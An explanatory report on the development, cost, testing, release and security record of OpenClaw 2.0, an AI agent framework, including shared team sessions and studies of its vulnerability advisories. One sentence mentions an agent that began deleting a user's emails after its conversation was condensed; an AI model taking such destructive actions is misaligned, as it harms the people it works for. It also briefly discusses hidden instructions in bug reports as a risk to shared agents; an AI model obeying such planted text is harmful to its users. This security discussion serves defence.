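Assigning the session to Tom leaves some things with Nadia. If she started it with her own account at an AI company, Tom's prompts normally use that account too, so she may pay for his work. Only she or an administrator can archive the session. But the agent now follows Tom's saved personal instructions, even when Nadia writes the prompt.

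Colin Johnson, who runs the company Solvely, described a handover in which the developer taking over his project joined the existing conversation with the agent instead of relying on a separate document. Writing about Johnson's post, Franzen quotes the remark that "the session itself became the handoff document". This is one user's account, and it doesn't measure the time saved.

A long session can also be a poor introduction to a task. The newcomer may have to read through hours of failed attempts to find the few decisions that matter, and the agent may repeat a mistaken assumption from the first day. The agent also may no longer have the whole record, because the harness condenses long conversations, as it did before Summer Yue's agent began deleting emails. A short written summary at each handover would help both the newcomer and the agent, and anyone who needed the details could still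 read the full session.

### Why everyone on a Gateway must trust one another

Anyone who can prompt an agent can have it do anything it can do. For example, if the team's agent can merge code, a colleague who can prompt it may be able to merge code through it. OpenClaw calls session ownership and visibility in the sidebar "usability features, not security boundaries".

Administrators can limit which sessions and agents each person may use, and can force someone's new sessions into a sandbox. OpenClaw still treats everyone on the Gateway as trusted. The project tells teams to set up separate Gateways for people or organisations that don't trust each other, ideally on separate machines.

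The project therefore couldn't have safely put all 933 contributors on team.openclaw.ai, because most of the 569 newcomers were strangers to the maintainers. A shared agent suits a core team whose members know each other, but it doesn't help an open-source project decide which outsiders to trust.

Even within a trusted team, a shared agent makes a stolen login more dangerous, because the thief can use the agent's access as well as the victim's. Hidden instructions in a bug report are another risk. According to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger advises teams to restrict who can give an agent instructions and to run shared agents in a sandbox. OpenClaw also recommends a strong recent model for shared Gateways, since newer models resist hidden instructions better.

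Teams should also give each person a separate sign-in. A small team can use one shared password, but then the Gateway can't record who did what.

### From terminal windows to a hundred agents

In a post that Willison quotes, Steinberger described how he worked in 2025, running three to eight copies of Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, side by side on his own computer. Most of the agents worked in the same folder. He had tried pull requests and separate working copies of the code, but always went back to this arrangement. His habits may help explain why so many commits in May 2026 had no pull request.

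By then, the operation had grown to about 100 Codex instances, serving a team that The Decoder puts at about three people. The instances reviewed pull requests, wrote fixes, checked commits for security holes, and reported slower benchmark results in the team's chat. Some opened pull requests that fitted the project's plans. Others listened to meetings and started work on features while people were still discussing them.

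The team had therefore automated a great deal before it set out to build OpenClaw with OpenClaw. In the summer, OpenClaw became the developers' main harness, and they could work in the same sessions for the first time.

### What the agents cost in May

In mid-May, Steinberger posted a screenshot of the bill. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* gives the total as $1,305,088.81 over 30 days, for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests. Tokens are short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and companies charge for both. A request is one call to the model, and an agent usually makes many during a task. The most-used model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

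OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, paid the bill. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the spending as an investment in research on how people would develop software if tokens cost nothing.

The average request used about 79,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, and agents don't write that much code in one step. Most of the 603 billion tokens were probably text that the models read, because a harness typically sends the earlier conversation, opened files and command results with every request. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much code the models produced.

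The bill was high partly because the team used "fast mode", which gives quicker answers at a higher price. Tom's Hardware reports that Steinberger estimated the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it. The Decoder reports that he expected a 70% saving, which would leave about $392,000. The Next Web gives both estimates, although $300,000 would be a 77% saving.

| Cost | With fast mode | Without fast mode (estimate) |
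|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1,305,089 | $300,000 to $392,000 |
| Per day | $43,500 | $10,000 to $13,000 |
| Per Codex instance, 30 days | $13,000 | $3,000 to $3,900 |
| Per request | 17 cents | 4 to 5 cents |
| Per million tokens | $2.16 | $0.50 to $0.65 |

The figures varied a lot around these averages. On the day Steinberger posted the screenshot, the account had logged $19,985.84 for 206,000 requests, or about 10 cents each.

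The price also depends on how a team pays. Tom's Hardware estimates that about 60 Codex subscriptions at $200 a month, or $12,000 in total, would have covered the work, because OpenAI gave subscribers far more use than their fee would buy at normal rates. OpenAI could withdraw that discount, so it is a risky basis for a long-term budget.

Dividing the bill by the 16,000 pull requests in 2.0 gives a meaningless figure of about $82 each. The bill runs from mid-April to mid-May, but the team merged most of the pull requests for 2.0 in July and August, when it was also moving to different tools. The 30 days probably include ClawSweeper's one-off clean-up in April. The agents also used tokens on pull requests that the maintainers rejected, and the bill leaves out whatever outside contributors paid for their own agents.

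Anyone planning a similar project could use the bill to roughly estimate the cost of running a fleet this size, but not the cost of a finished change. To work that out, they would have to record their own spending on each task, including tasks that failed.

This record is especially important for cloud agents. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, warns that they cost more than laptop agents for the same work and can hide waste. He also reports that Steinberger joked in a talk that tokens had been his main constraint the year before, and that he had fixed this by "joining OpenAI". The "infinite compute" in Steinberger's August post depended on arrangements that few other teams have.

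### How much Steinberger leaves to agents

Steinberger argues for keeping people involved even with almost unlimited tokens. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he objects to the term "vibe coding", which usually means accepting a model's code without reading it closely, and prefers "agentic engineering" for his own work. He jokes that he may slip into vibe coding after 3 a.m. and then has to clean up the next day.

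The extreme case is a "dark factory", in which agents write, test and release software and nobody reads the code. The name comes from factories that can leave the lights off because no people work there. cussid-huaz's notes on *State of the Claw* list a debate about dark factories among the audience's questions to Steinberger. They also describe taste as the engineering skill that survives, and mention system design and saying no. All three support the objection to fully automatic development that somebody has to choose which features to accept. Agents may be able to build any feature someone asks for, but a project that accepts them all becomes hard to use and maintain.

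Steinberger's own practice came close to a dark factory in places. In May, an agent could pick up an idea from a meeting and open a pull request, and a second agent could review it. A person still made the final decision in most cases. But Steinberger's objection holds in practice only if people have time to consider what the agents propose, and at that month's pace they often can't have had enough time.

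### What would verify the claim

There is fairly good evidence that the core team used OpenClaw heavily by August. Steinberger discussed it in public before the release, the announcement explains why the team needed shared sessions, and the software has detailed features for this kind of work. But it all comes from people with a product to promote, and it doesn't show how many of the changes in 2.0 went through the shared agent.

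The commit records can't show how much of the code AI wrote. Each commit carries an account name, but a developer can commit an agent's work under their own name, and an agent can commit a line that a person dictated word for word. A squash merge can combine code from several people and agents into a single commit. The co-author credits from shared sessions name the people who steered the agent, not the model. OpenClaw's session records show who sent prompts but not which words were theirs.

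Declarations under the disclosure rule, which the project has since dropped, could show only the minimum that agents contributed. It is also unclear who counts as the author when a person describes a fix exactly and an agent types it.

It would be easier to check how many changes came from shared sessions. OpenClaw can link the pull requests it generates to their sessions, so the project could randomly sample 300 pull requests that maintainers opened for 2.0 and count how many have links. This would estimate the linked share to within about six percentage points. The share produced in sessions could be higher, since some of those pull requests may lack a link. For each session in the sample, the project could also report which model was used and whether OpenClaw or an attached harness edited the files.

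Outsiders could check part of this if the project made the sampled sessions public. OpenClaw has a setting that lets anyone with the link read a session's conversation and summaries of the agent's steps. The team would first have to search the sessions for passwords and private messages, because the setting exposes the existing conversation as well as anything added later.

Steinberger's "game changer" claim needs a separate test, because a team can use a tool for everything without working any better. The summer's commit counts were only slightly above June's, which gives little sign of a jump in speed, though the switch to pull requests may have lowered the counts by combining small commits. A better test would compare similar tasks from before and after the move by how long each took, how much of the maintainers' time it needed and how often someone had to fix the result later.

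## Testing and shipping seven weeks of changes

Until July 2026, OpenClaw usually published a new version within a day or two of the last one. It then went nearly seven weeks without a regular release. In the 2.0 announcement, OpenClaw explains that the team was growing, and that the volume and pace of its work had outgrown both the code's foundation and the release process. The team rebuilt both at once, then took extra time to check that the result worked for new users and people upgrading.

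While regular releases were paused, OpenClaw continued to publish other versions. By late July, it had released at least four test versions, or betas, of an update numbered 2026.7.2, as well as a maintenance release, 2026.6.33, for people who preferred an older version. It never released a finished 2026.7.2, and the next regular release was 2026.8.1. The team had probably planned an ordinary July update that kept growing, which would fit the announcement's title, "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally".

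### Small releases and large ones

A small release makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. Suppose reminders stop working after an update. Developers can build the version halfway through the list of changes and test reminders there to learn which half contains the fault. They then split that half and repeat the test until one change remains. This takes at most eight builds for 150 pull requests, roughly the average per release before the pause, and at most 14 for 16,000.

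Six extra builds are not much work for an agent, but the method relies on the fault appearing every time and on every version tested being able to run. A large release also brings many faults at once, and one can hide another. By the time a fault is found, the person who made the change may have forgotten the details. Users who go back to the previous version also give up seven weeks of fixes instead of two days' worth.

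On the other hand, even a small release needs installation tests, release notes and publication. Frequent releases also leave users on many different old versions, and the next update has to work from all of them. Some changes can't be released in parts. OpenClaw had good reason to hold back its new database and setup process until they were ready, but less reason to hold back thousands of unrelated bug fixes. It could have released the most important fixes in small updates to the July version, although someone would have had to copy each one across and test it there.

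### Testing one pull request

A developer normally starts with the checks for the parts they changed. According to OpenClaw's *Local checks and Testbox*, a program compares the edited files with the main branch to choose them. For a change to the core program, it chooses type checks, which catch mistakes such as passing text where the code needs a number, and a linter, which looks for suspicious patterns. A change that affects only the tests needs fewer checks.

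GitHub then runs the project's CI. In the July version of OpenClaw's *CI pipeline*, the first job sorts the changes in a similar way and skips slow tests for unrelated areas. This saves a lot of time, but the sorting rules can mistakenly treat an affected area as unrelated, so the project also needs complete test runs.

Running every test on one machine would take too long, so OpenClaw divides the tests among many machines. The run ends when the last machine finishes. If six machines share an hour of tests equally, the run takes ten minutes, but if one machine gets 20 minutes of tests, the run takes 20. OpenClaw used to divide the browser app's tests by the size of their source files, but a short file can contain a slow test, so during the work on 2.0 it switched to measured running times.

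Slow tests were a serious problem. About 20 of the 27 improvements in OpenClaw's list of maintainer changes speed up tests, CI or release preparation. At 327 merges a day, one extra minute of testing per pull request adds more than five hours of daily waiting.

Unreliable tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, also waste time. If a project has 1,000 tests and each fails once in 1,000 runs even though the code is correct, only 37% of complete runs will pass. Some of OpenClaw's Gateway tests passed or failed depending on the order in which they ran. In other cases, one test file left behind a mock (a fake version of part of the program) that affected the next file.

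OpenClaw separated many of these tests, which removes the cause. In other places it added retries or longer time limits, which can be right for a slow machine but can also hide a real, occasional fault.

### Disposable test machines

A developer's laptop can't run every test. It may have the wrong operating system or lack the passwords for a messaging service, and several agents testing at once can overload it. Maintainers can instead use Crabbox, OpenClaw's tool for running checks on borrowed remote machines. OpenClaw's *Crabbox* describes the tool as a layer that organises the work, while the machines come from Amazon's cloud or from the project's sponsor, Blacksmith, which calls its version Testbox.

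Borrowing a machine takes time, and the machine starts without the stored results that speed up repeated tests on a laptop. OpenClaw's *Blacksmith Testbox* therefore tells agents to test ordinary work locally and to use a Testbox when they need passwords, online services, another operating system or the same conditions as CI.

A remote test can also run on code that differs slightly from the commit. Crabbox copies the files in the developer's folder, but Git, the program that records changes, may have a different version ready to commit. If an agent edits a file after preparing the commit, the remote machine tests the edited version, which isn't in the commit. The developer has to make sure the two match before treating the result as evidence.

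The remote machines were not always available, and one change in 2.0 lets trusted test runs continue without them. A project that copies this arrangement should plan for the same problem.

### When two good changes fail together

Programmers call it merge skew when two people start from the same version of the code, each test only their own change, and the two changes clash.

In this invented example, OpenClaw has a function called "wait", and "wait(30)" pauses the program for 30 seconds. Iris changes the function to count in milliseconds and corrects every place that uses it. Meanwhile, Paul adds code that waits 30 seconds before resending a failed Slack message. He writes "wait(30)", which is correct in his copy.

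| Version of the code | Unit used by "wait" | Pause before Paul's retry | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris's branch | milliseconds | Paul's code isn't there | pass |
| Paul's branch | seconds | 30 seconds | pass |
| Main line after both merges | milliseconds | 0.03 seconds | fail, if a test measures the pause |

Iris and Paul edited different files, so Git reports no conflict. If no test measures the pause, the fault reaches users, and OpenClaw sends Slack a burst of repeated messages whenever something goes wrong.

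OpenClaw's record of 2.0 also includes a fix that restores CI after "declaration and smoke-test drift", which sounds like a problem similar to the clash that only broke formatting rules. (A smoke test is a quick check that the program basically works.) The record can't show how many clashes went unnoticed.

A merge queue prevents most of these failures by testing each pull request together with the ones ahead of it. But if a test run takes 20 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge only three changes an hour, while OpenClaw averaged about 14. The project could test changes in groups, but when a group failed, it would have to find out which change was responsible.

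OpenClaw relied on testing the main line after merges. In July, each new commit waited 90 seconds before its full test run, and if a newer commit arrived during the wait, the run was cancelled. If merges had arrived at random at the average rate for 2.0, this would have cancelled about 29% of the runs. The next run still included the earlier change, but if it failed, more than one change could have been the cause.

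By December, OpenClaw had switched to hourly test runs, according to its *Scheduled and maintenance workflows*. It had also moved most Windows, Mac and iPhone tests out of ordinary pull requests, and it acknowledges that some failures can now "appear after merge". If changes arrived as fast as they did during 2.0, developers would have about 14 to investigate after a failed hourly run. This approach takes less computing than running every test on every pull request, but developers may build on broken code for up to an hour, or longer if a run is late.

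### Freezing the release

A team can't finish testing a release if the code changes every few minutes, so OpenClaw limits its release branch to changes the release needs. In its April instructions, OpenClaw told maintainers to check that the main line was passing its tests before they created the branch.

Maintainers have to track which branch needs each fix. A fix that goes only to the main line misses the release, and one that goes only to the release branch may be missing from the next version. According to the handbook, maintainers should tie urgent fixes to the branch that will ship them.

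The branch then goes through Full Release Validation. In May, OpenClaw listed four groups of tests: Vitest, Docker, QA Lab and Package. Vitest runs tests of the code, and Docker runs software in isolated containers. QA Lab tests conversations and other realistic tasks, and the Package tests use the file that people will install.

Under the June rules, maintainers were to fix any failure on the release branch and rerun the smallest part of the testing that could prove the fix. They repeated all of it only if the fix made earlier results out of date. This can save hours, but someone has to judge correctly what else the fix might affect.

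By October, OpenClaw's *Release policy* required the person leading a release to classify every failed test as a blocker or a flake, meaning a failure caused by an unreliable test. The team could rerun a test classified as a flake at most twice on the same code, and had to keep the original failure on record and open an issue or pull request to deal with it. These conditions are sensible because a test that fails half the time due to a real fault has a 75% chance of passing at least one of two reruns. A pass alone therefore can't prove that an unreliable test caused the original failure.

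By then, OpenClaw had also dropped the April requirement. Test failures on the main branch no longer delayed a release, because the tests required for a release ran on the release branch.

The release tools needed repairs until late August. At least 13 pull requests labelled as release fixes have numbers above 131,500, so they probably date from the last ten days or so before 2.0. One repaired a check that failed because the comparison with the main line had grown too large. Another dealt with rate limits, GitHub's caps on how many requests an account can make. Release programs and agents had been requesting test results from GitHub too often. OpenClaw also began storing some of GitHub's responses and told maintainers to check less often.

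When a team changes its product and its release tools at the same time, either one can cause a test to fail. Rebuilding the release process first and trying it on a few small updates would have been safer.

### Upgrades, betas and the published package

Under its June procedure, OpenClaw tested both a fresh installation and an update on virtual computers, using the exact package it planned to publish. It tested both because a program that works on a new computer can still fail on one with old settings, add-ons and conversations.

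Faults in the old version can also affect an update, because the old version starts it. The new version can't repair an updater that is already on someone's computer, so a later OpenClaw test runs the latest published updater on the new package, with two artificial agents already set up.

For 2.0, OpenClaw changed supported updates so that they inspect the existing installation first. If the new package seems unsafe, the update stops and the old command-line program still works. One known gap at release was that people who had installed version 2026.7.1 with pnpm 11, a tool for installing JavaScript software, had to run a command by hand once.

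By October, the full tests covered nine combinations of installing and upgrading on Linux, Windows and macOS. OpenClaw had published more than 100 versions by then, and people can combine them with any number of add-ons and settings, so no team could test every combination.

Betas help with this because volunteers try them on their own computers. Besides the July betas, OpenClaw prepared at least a fourth beta of 2026.8.1. Poor speed test results didn't block a beta, but under the October policy they would block a stable release. OpenClaw hasn't published how many people used the betas, so it is hard to judge how much real use 2.0 had before its release.

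Finally, the project has to publish the same package it tested, because rebuilding it after testing can produce a different file if a tool or outside component has changed. OpenClaw's October policy for official plugins is to build the file once, test it, record its identity and publish the same bytes. For 2.0, OpenClaw tied its Telegram test results to the exact package. It also kept the provenance record from npm, the online registry from which most users install OpenClaw. This record identifies the code and the automated process that produced a package.

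These records protect against mix-ups and someone swapping the file. They can't reveal a fault that the tests missed, or malicious code that a trusted maintainer merged.

### Moving conversations into SQLite

The riskiest part of the upgrade was the move to SQLite, a database that keeps its data in an ordinary file on the user's computer. OpenClaw used to store conversations in text files. It now keeps one shared database and one for each agent, which contains that agent's conversations, memory indexes and login information, according to OpenClaw's *Database schemas*.

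A database's schema defines its tables and columns. When OpenClaw changes the schema, the program has to convert existing data, which is called a migration. All releases up to 2026.7.1 used version 1 of the agent schema. The first July beta raised it to version 7 and the second to version 9, and two more versions were already due to follow. Beta testers could therefore have databases on several schema versions, and the final release had to migrate them all.

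The migration goes only one way. Once the new version has converted the data, an older version won't open it. Users who want to go back have three choices:

- restore a backup from before the update
- start the old version with an empty data folder and leave the converted data for later
- edit the database by hand, which OpenClaw doesn't support and which can lose data

This made every other fault in 2.0 more serious. Normally, someone whose Telegram messages stop working after an update can return to the old version until a fix arrives. After the migration, they would have to restore old data and do without any conversations since the backup.

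In its June plan, OpenClaw decided that the program would read only the new database in normal use, and that the old files would serve only as material for the migration. Supporting both formats for a while would have made it easier to go back, but the two copies could have become inconsistent, and developers would have had to test every feature twice. OpenClaw's choice kept the code simpler but put most of the risk into one conversion on each user's computer.

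According to the notes for a later release, OpenClaw kept the original files after the migration, so users could go back to them. It also offered a command to delete the files, with a warning that this permanently removed that option. But conversations from after the migration would exist only in the database.

During the work on 2.0, OpenClaw began requiring approval before anyone raised the schema version, because a contributor adding a small feature could unknowingly prevent every user from returning to the previous release. Two late fixes dealt with cases where an old version was run with a newer database. The Gateway was supposed to stop when this happened, but the operating system could restart it repeatedly.

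The rules later became more exact. Under OpenClaw's *Versioning contract*, a change can keep the schema version only if older programs can still read the database safely. A new table usually meets this test because older programs ignore it. A new column does only if it can be empty and has no default value or other conditions. The agent schema has since passed version 30, so the rules haven't stopped frequent changes.

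A project planning a similar migration should release it separately, with as few other changes as possible. If something then goes wrong, the migration is the most likely cause, and users who return to the previous version lose little else.

### Writing release notes for 17,675 changes

At one minute per change, a person would need about 295 hours, or 37 eight-hour days, to read and sort the titles in 2.0. OpenClaw has its agents do much of this work. It instructs them to write new release notes before every beta and stable release, based on the code's history and not on earlier drafts. Drafts go out of date quickly when people keep adding, replacing and reversing changes. The agents group the changes by what matters to users and must keep every relevant pull request number and every thank-you to a human contributor.

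The project had already used this approach for smaller releases. The release notes for OpenClaw *2026.6.9* have a short summary followed by an "audited record" of every pull request merged since the previous version. The complete record for 2.0 was too long for one page, so the project divided it by subject and put routine maintenance on eight pages with links to the original changes.

A program can find missing or repeated entries in such a record by comparing it with the code's history, but inaccurate summaries and important changes placed in the wrong group are harder for it to detect.

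Maintainers were still correcting the release notes shortly before the release. They added four missing fixes, removed an entry that didn't belong and brought the notes on GitHub under a single checked process. A late pull request, #133104, ensured that the notes kept changes marked as "breaking", which can stop an existing setup from working. Without it, the notes could have left out a change that users needed to know about before upgrading.

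## What broke, and how good the code was

InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* reports that some users upgraded to 2.0 smoothly, while others had failed migrations, broken Gateways, lost automations or trouble logging in to their AI models. InfoQ gives no numbers for either group. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), published the day after the release, repeats the project's advice to back up before upgrading.

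### The first repairs

OpenClaw's next release, 2026.8.2, contained fixes for all four problems:

| Complaint about 2.0 | Repair in 2026.8.2 |
|---|---|
| Failed migrations | An update stops if it can't finish moving the conversations, instead of reporting success |
| Broken Gateways | After a failed update, the updater can restart the Gateway once it has verified that the installed version is safe |
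| Lost automations | The program keeps or recovers valid scheduled jobs from before the upgrade |
| Login errors | The Mac app can leave a stalled sign-in, and model requests go to the intended provider |

OpenClaw probably had its first repairs ready within a few days. The 784 pull requests in 2026.8.2 would take 2.4 days at the average rate for 2.0, and an estimate based on the numbers of its newest items is about the same.

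These fixes confirm that each kind of fault existed, but they don't show how many people had it. The migration fault was especially bad because an update could report success when the migration was unfinished, and the user might not notice missing conversations until much later. In another case, OpenClaw's repair program, Doctor, completed the migration but kept the database locked, which stopped the Gateway from starting. OpenClaw also fixed conversations in which the agent ran a tool or acknowledged a request but never gave an answer.

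Repairs continued in 2026.9.1. OpenClaw restored the option to connect custom and local models during guided setup, which the rebuilt setup in 2.0 had probably lost, although simpler setup was one of the two original aims of 2.0. The updater also began to check whether an installation was ready before restarting it. If the agent's local memory wasn't set up, for example, it stopped the update and showed instructions for fixing the problem. In the 2026.9.2 line, OpenClaw was still adjusting how older updaters handle a newer database.

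OpenClaw itself lists two regressions in 2026.9.1. The message box took slightly longer to become ready in one test, and screen readers may no longer announce which conversation a pin button belongs to. Listing known faults lets users decide whether to wait, but the project still released a version with an accessibility fault it knew about.

OpenClaw has not published how many faults 2.0 had or how many changes it reversed. The number of reversals would be a poor measure of code quality, because a maintainer with an agent can often patch a bad change as quickly as undo it, and undoing one change in a release this large may break others that rely on it.

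### Complaints about earlier versions

Users had reported similar problems for months. In *The OpenClaw Update That Probably Broke Your AI Setup*, MrClaw207 traces login failures to a bug in version 2026.5.5, which OpenClaw fixed in 2026.5.6. In *I read the 35-comment OpenClaw upgrade meltdown so you don’t have to*, Winstand describes a Reddit user whose installation updated itself overnight to 2026.5.12. Scheduled jobs stopped, the program no longer read the key for the user's AI service, and every message produced the same error.

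In June, version 2026.6.5 moved logins and scheduled jobs into SQLite and required users to migrate their data, according to Olares, whose home-server system can run OpenClaw. *OpenClaw Upgrade Plan* records a later decision not to install 2026.6.8, mainly because OpenClaw still hadn't fixed an older fault in image generation. It also lists a new fault that could stop the Gateway from starting. TechSpot reports similar complaints about Gateways through July.

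At least one of the upgrade problems may have been old. OpenClaw links its upgrade repairs in 2026.8.2 to three earlier items. One of them, number 90,551, was probably opened more than two months before 2.0 came out, because its number is close to those of the June faults in the upgrade plan.

The complaints can't show whether 2.0 failed more often than these earlier versions. OpenClaw hasn't published how many people upgraded, and 200 reports of a failed upgrade would mean a 10% failure rate among 2,000 users but 0.1% among 200,000. People whose upgrade worked rarely post about it, and several people may report the same fault. A scheduled job that stops without an error may go unnoticed for weeks.

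Winstand's account of the May update shows that a single discussion can mislead. The complaint had 35 comments and 10 upvotes, but a post praising the same version had 19 upvotes. The article also promotes a paid AI service, so it isn't a neutral survey of opinion. Winstand advises people who rely on OpenClaw to turn off automatic updates, keep a version that works, and test messaging and scheduled jobs after each upgrade, which is still sound advice.

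The OpenClaw project could measure for itself how often updates fail. Since version 2026.8.2, the program has recorded failed automatic updates. If enough users agreed to share the outcome of every update, including the successful ones, the project could compare releases and identify the computers or settings on which updates fail most often.

### Security reports and confirmed flaws

Anyone can send a project a security report, and the report may be wrong. Maintainers confirm a flaw by reproducing it or finding the fault in the code. They then normally fix it and publish an advisory, a public notice listing the affected versions and what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw.

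OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, includes an OpenClaw flaw listed as *GHSA-5xfq-5mr7-426q* (2026). OpenClaw used conversation IDs to locate files but didn't check them properly, so a specially written ID could point outside the intended folder. The attacker first had to log in to the Gateway, which by default accepts connections only from the same computer. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.9, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.2.12. The advisory links to the commit with the fix, so other people can check it.

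In his April talk, Steinberger said the project had received 1,142 security reports, about 16.6 a day, of which 99 were marked critical. AI Engineer adds that OpenClaw had published roughly 469 and closed 60%. Steinberger thought AI agents had produced many of the reports and complained that the reports rarely came with useful fixes. Maintainers still had to examine the reports carefully because they couldn't trust automated systems to settle every case.

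Maintainers closed about 685 of the 1,142 reports (60 per cent). If all 469 published reports were among those, roughly two-thirds of the closed reports described real flaws, which is too many to dismiss the reports as AI-generated noise. Maintainers closed the other 216 or so without publishing them, though some of these may have been duplicates of real ones. The undecided reports may have been weaker.

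The most detailed study of the confirmed flaws is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, looked for the commit that fixed each flaw, and downloaded the affected files as they were just before the fix. They couldn't find the fix for 130 advisories, and 26 others had no code their tools could scan, which left 446.

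Of these advisories, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest group, with 77, involved bypassing a permission check. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 let an attacker insert commands for the computer to run. These are familiar programming mistakes, but they matter more in a program with OpenClaw's access.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories up to 15 April by the part of the program involved. The Gateway accounts for 121, incoming messages from chat apps for 119, and the rules for deciding which commands the agent may run for 77. The study attributes many of these flaws to a shared design mistake. OpenClaw checked a command's text to determine whether it was safe, but an attacker can often write the same command in a different way.

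Only 3% of the advisories that Zhang and colleagues kept were critical, compared with 9% of the reports Steinberger counted. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that reporters often rated their findings too highly, or that maintainers rated them too low. Steinberger argues that standard severity scores exaggerate the danger because they don't account for how people use the program. He said one flaw got the highest possible score but mattered only in a permission setup that hardly anyone used.

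However, some users do run OpenClaw in unsafe ways. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found tens of thousands of agent installations exposed on the internet, where attackers could run their own code on them. A flaw that is harmless under the recommended settings can be serious on those machines.

### How much automatic scanners find

Zhang and colleagues also tested two widely used security scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the old versions of the files. They counted a flaw as found if a scanner gave any warning in a file that the fix later changed, even if the warning was about something else. Under this generous rule, Semgrep found 22% of the 217 flaws published from April onwards, CodeQL found 14%, and the two together found 31%.

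The researchers then wrote extra rules for agent software, based only on the advisories from before April. With these rules, Semgrep found 67% of the later flaws and CodeQL found 75%. But when they ran both scanners on OpenClaw's code from 5 June and checked 25 warnings from each, only three of each 25 were correct. That is about seven false alarms for every real fault. Because they checked only 50 warnings, the true share of correct warnings could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

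A language model might filter out many of the false alarms, but models also miss real problems. Xiong and Zhang studied three scanners that check add-on instructions on ClawHub, including one based on a language model. Two experts judged 180 add-ons without seeing the scanners' results. When the results are weighted to represent the 276 add-ons the sample came from, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the cases the experts wanted a person to review. These add-ons are not part of OpenClaw's own code, though, and Codex may do better at reviewing pull requests.

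### The security response

OpenClaw's team had Codex check commits for security holes and also tried to rely less on outside code. Koc told GitHub that the team had reviewed its dependencies, cut the number in the core program and got to know the maintainers of the rest. One reason was an attack on Axios, a package that OpenClaw did not use directly. The attack still affected OpenClaw because its Microsoft Teams or Slack integration used Axios.

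OpenClaw also took part in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which teaches maintainers about security and connects them with others facing the same problems. Lehman said the programme had taught him what to ask his agents to do, which is useful when agents do much of the checking. However, GitHub runs the programme and has published no measure of its effect on OpenClaw.

Engineers from NVIDIA and other companies helped review reports and strengthen the code. According to Steinberger, volunteers alone struggled to keep up, and rushed security fixes can break the product. A project that expects many reports therefore needs people to test fixes as well as people to judge reports.

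Version 2.0 now hides passwords and keys from the chat history and the model, shows where a plugin came from before installing it, and can restrict the agent to one folder. If an automation's behaviour changes, the user's earlier approval expires. TechSpot notes that sandboxing is still off by default. Maintainers told GitHub that users complained when restrictions were tightened, so turning sandboxing on by default has a drawback, but new users are the least likely to know that they should turn it on themselves.

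The two studies' totals imply that OpenClaw published about 6.3 advisories a day up to 15 April and 4.4 a day over the following month. The slowdown may mean that the code improved, but people may also have looked less hard for flaws, or maintainers may have taken longer to publish advisories.

### Security problems in code new to 2.0

Neither study covers code from the seven weeks before 2.0, so they can't show whether the release made OpenClaw more or less secure. The notes for 2026.8.2 contain some clues.

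One fix replaced a vulnerable version of Sharp, a third-party library for processing images. OpenClaw acknowledges that one separately installed memory plugin may still bring in the old version, although the plugin doesn't use the affected part for its main work.

Another fix addressed something closer to a security flaw in the new code. Shared cloud sessions were the largest addition in 2.0, and 2026.8.2 made sessions keep their limits on which tools the agent could use when they moved to a cloud machine. It also applied permission changes to work already in progress. Before this, a running task could have kept its old permissions after an administrator restricted the agent. The two related items are numbered 131,661 and 131,947, so people probably opened them shortly before 2.0 came out.

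A design decision can also expose private data. A later OpenClaw release, with 1,245 pull requests, let agents with the right tools read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless the settings forbade it. The upgrade notes warned people who run several agents on one Gateway to review their settings before upgrading. The change fits the project's rule that everyone on a Gateway must trust one another, but a team that upgraded without reading the notes could have shared conversations it meant to keep private.

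### How other fast-moving projects compare

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source coding agents with two established programming tools, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line program. The figures below cover March 2025 to February 2026. Those for OpenClaw come from its own announcement and commit counts.

| Project | Releases per week | Commits per day | Median review time | Issues closed |
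|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34 | 3 hours | 54% |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13 | 3 hours | 78% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21 | 4 hours | 82% |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 20 | 18 hours | 57% |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 3 | 4 hours | 69% |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 48 | about 45 minutes | 89% |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 5 | 39 hours | 82% |
| OpenClaw | 3.2 (before 2.0) | 265 (July and August 2026) | not published | not published |

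The release counts for the agents include test versions. For example, fewer than 50 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were finished versions. The study treats short review times as a sign of the agents' unusual pace, yet VS Code had the shortest. A quick merge therefore doesn't prove that nobody understood the change, especially in a project with a large paid team.

OpenClaw had to deal with more changes and issue reports at once than any other project in the comparison. It had nearly eight times as many commits a day as OpenCode, the busiest of the five agents. People opened 11,211 issues in March, according to Xiong and Zhang, or about 362 a day, compared with 110 a day at VS Code. Popularity and duplicate reports explain part of the issue count, so it isn't a measure of bugs.

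Ben Sghaier and colleagues then tested whether an agent improved as its developers changed the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code twice on the same 50 programming tasks, using the same model each time. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend. Solving one more task raises the score for a single run by two percentage points, so some of the variation is chance. The amount of text the model processed rose more clearly, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

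In one case, token use rose by 52% from one release to the next while the share of solved tasks stayed at 26%. The researchers traced the increase mainly to two pull requests that changed how the agent searched code and received results from its tools. Both had passed every automatic check, because the tests checked only whether the code worked, not how the agent behaved with it.

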